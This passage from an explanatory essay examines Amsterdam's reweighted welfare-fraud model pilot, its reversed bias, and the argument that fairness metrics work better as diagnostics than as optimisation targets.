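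When groups' true rates differ, the mathematics rules out equality on every measure at once, but better evidence that clears honest people in the worst-affected group can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing the gap in false-alarm rates will "invariably" widen a gap on some other measure in such cases is therefore too strong. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also cites research suggesting that a developer can reduce false positives without necessarily adding false negatives.

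The city tested the reweighted model on live applications in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had started. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project. Its register entry still lists more equal treatment and fewer needless investigations among the model's advantages.

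The extra investigations are easier to explain than the reversed bias. More than half the training cases had warranted investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% was also the true rate, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 meant roughly a 9% chance that an application warranted investigation. In that case, the city was acting as if a missed case were about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. A higher threshold would have prevented the extra investigations, as Lighthouse Reports notes, but it might not have removed the bias.

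The cause of the reversal is unknown. The weights may have overcorrected, because the bias they offset in older applications was smaller in the new ones. The training data also came only from past investigations, so the selective labels problem remains. Lighthouse Reports adds that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, so small differences between versions of the model call for some caution.

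### Fairness metrics as targets and as diagnostics

Weerts and colleagues argue that anyone who forces a model to satisfy a fairness metric assumes an exception to Goodhart's law. A metric such as equal error rates is a proxy for something else, usually a fair distribution of benefits and burdens. It works as a proxy only under certain conditions, and equalizing the error rates does not create those conditions.

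One of their examples concerns a disease that often causes no symptoms in one group and whose treatment has severe side effects. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 people have it in both groups, and doctors correctly identify 80 of them in one group but only 50 in the other. Unequal treatment rates are a useful sign that something is wrong. But if the doctors have to equalise the rates, they must treat another 30 people in the group with fewer diagnoses, without knowing which ones are ill. If they chose at random from the undiagnosed people in that group, they would on average treat about two sick people and 28 healthy ones.

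Such examples show that enforcing a metric can hurt the people it is meant to protect, but not how often this happens. Weerts and colleagues also call fairness metrics "particularly sensitive" to Goodhart's law without comparing them with other kinds. They discuss equal error rates and equal rates of positive predictions, but their argument applies at least as strongly to treatment equality, which an office can satisfy by wrongly flagging ten more people.

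These problems are a reason to be careful about enforcing the metrics, but the metrics are still worth calculating. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam discovered the reversal in its pilot because it compared groups. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), Weerts says that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, which is a good reason to keep measuring once a model is in use.

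An inspector who finds error ratios of 10 and 5 should next check the four counts behind each ratio. In the benefits office, they would show equal error rates and twice as many honest claims in the larger group, so the gap would not be evidence of unequal treatment. If the false-alarm rates differed, the cause might be poor evidence, biased labels or a different threshold. Each cause needs its own remedy, and adding errors to the other group would not fix any of them.

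Amsterdam used its measure as a target when choosing the weights and as a diagnostic during the pilot. The pilot was informative because the developers could not have fitted the weights to applications that nobody had submitted yet. If the city had kept adjusting the model and running pilots until one showed no gap, that result would have been much weaker evidence of fairness.
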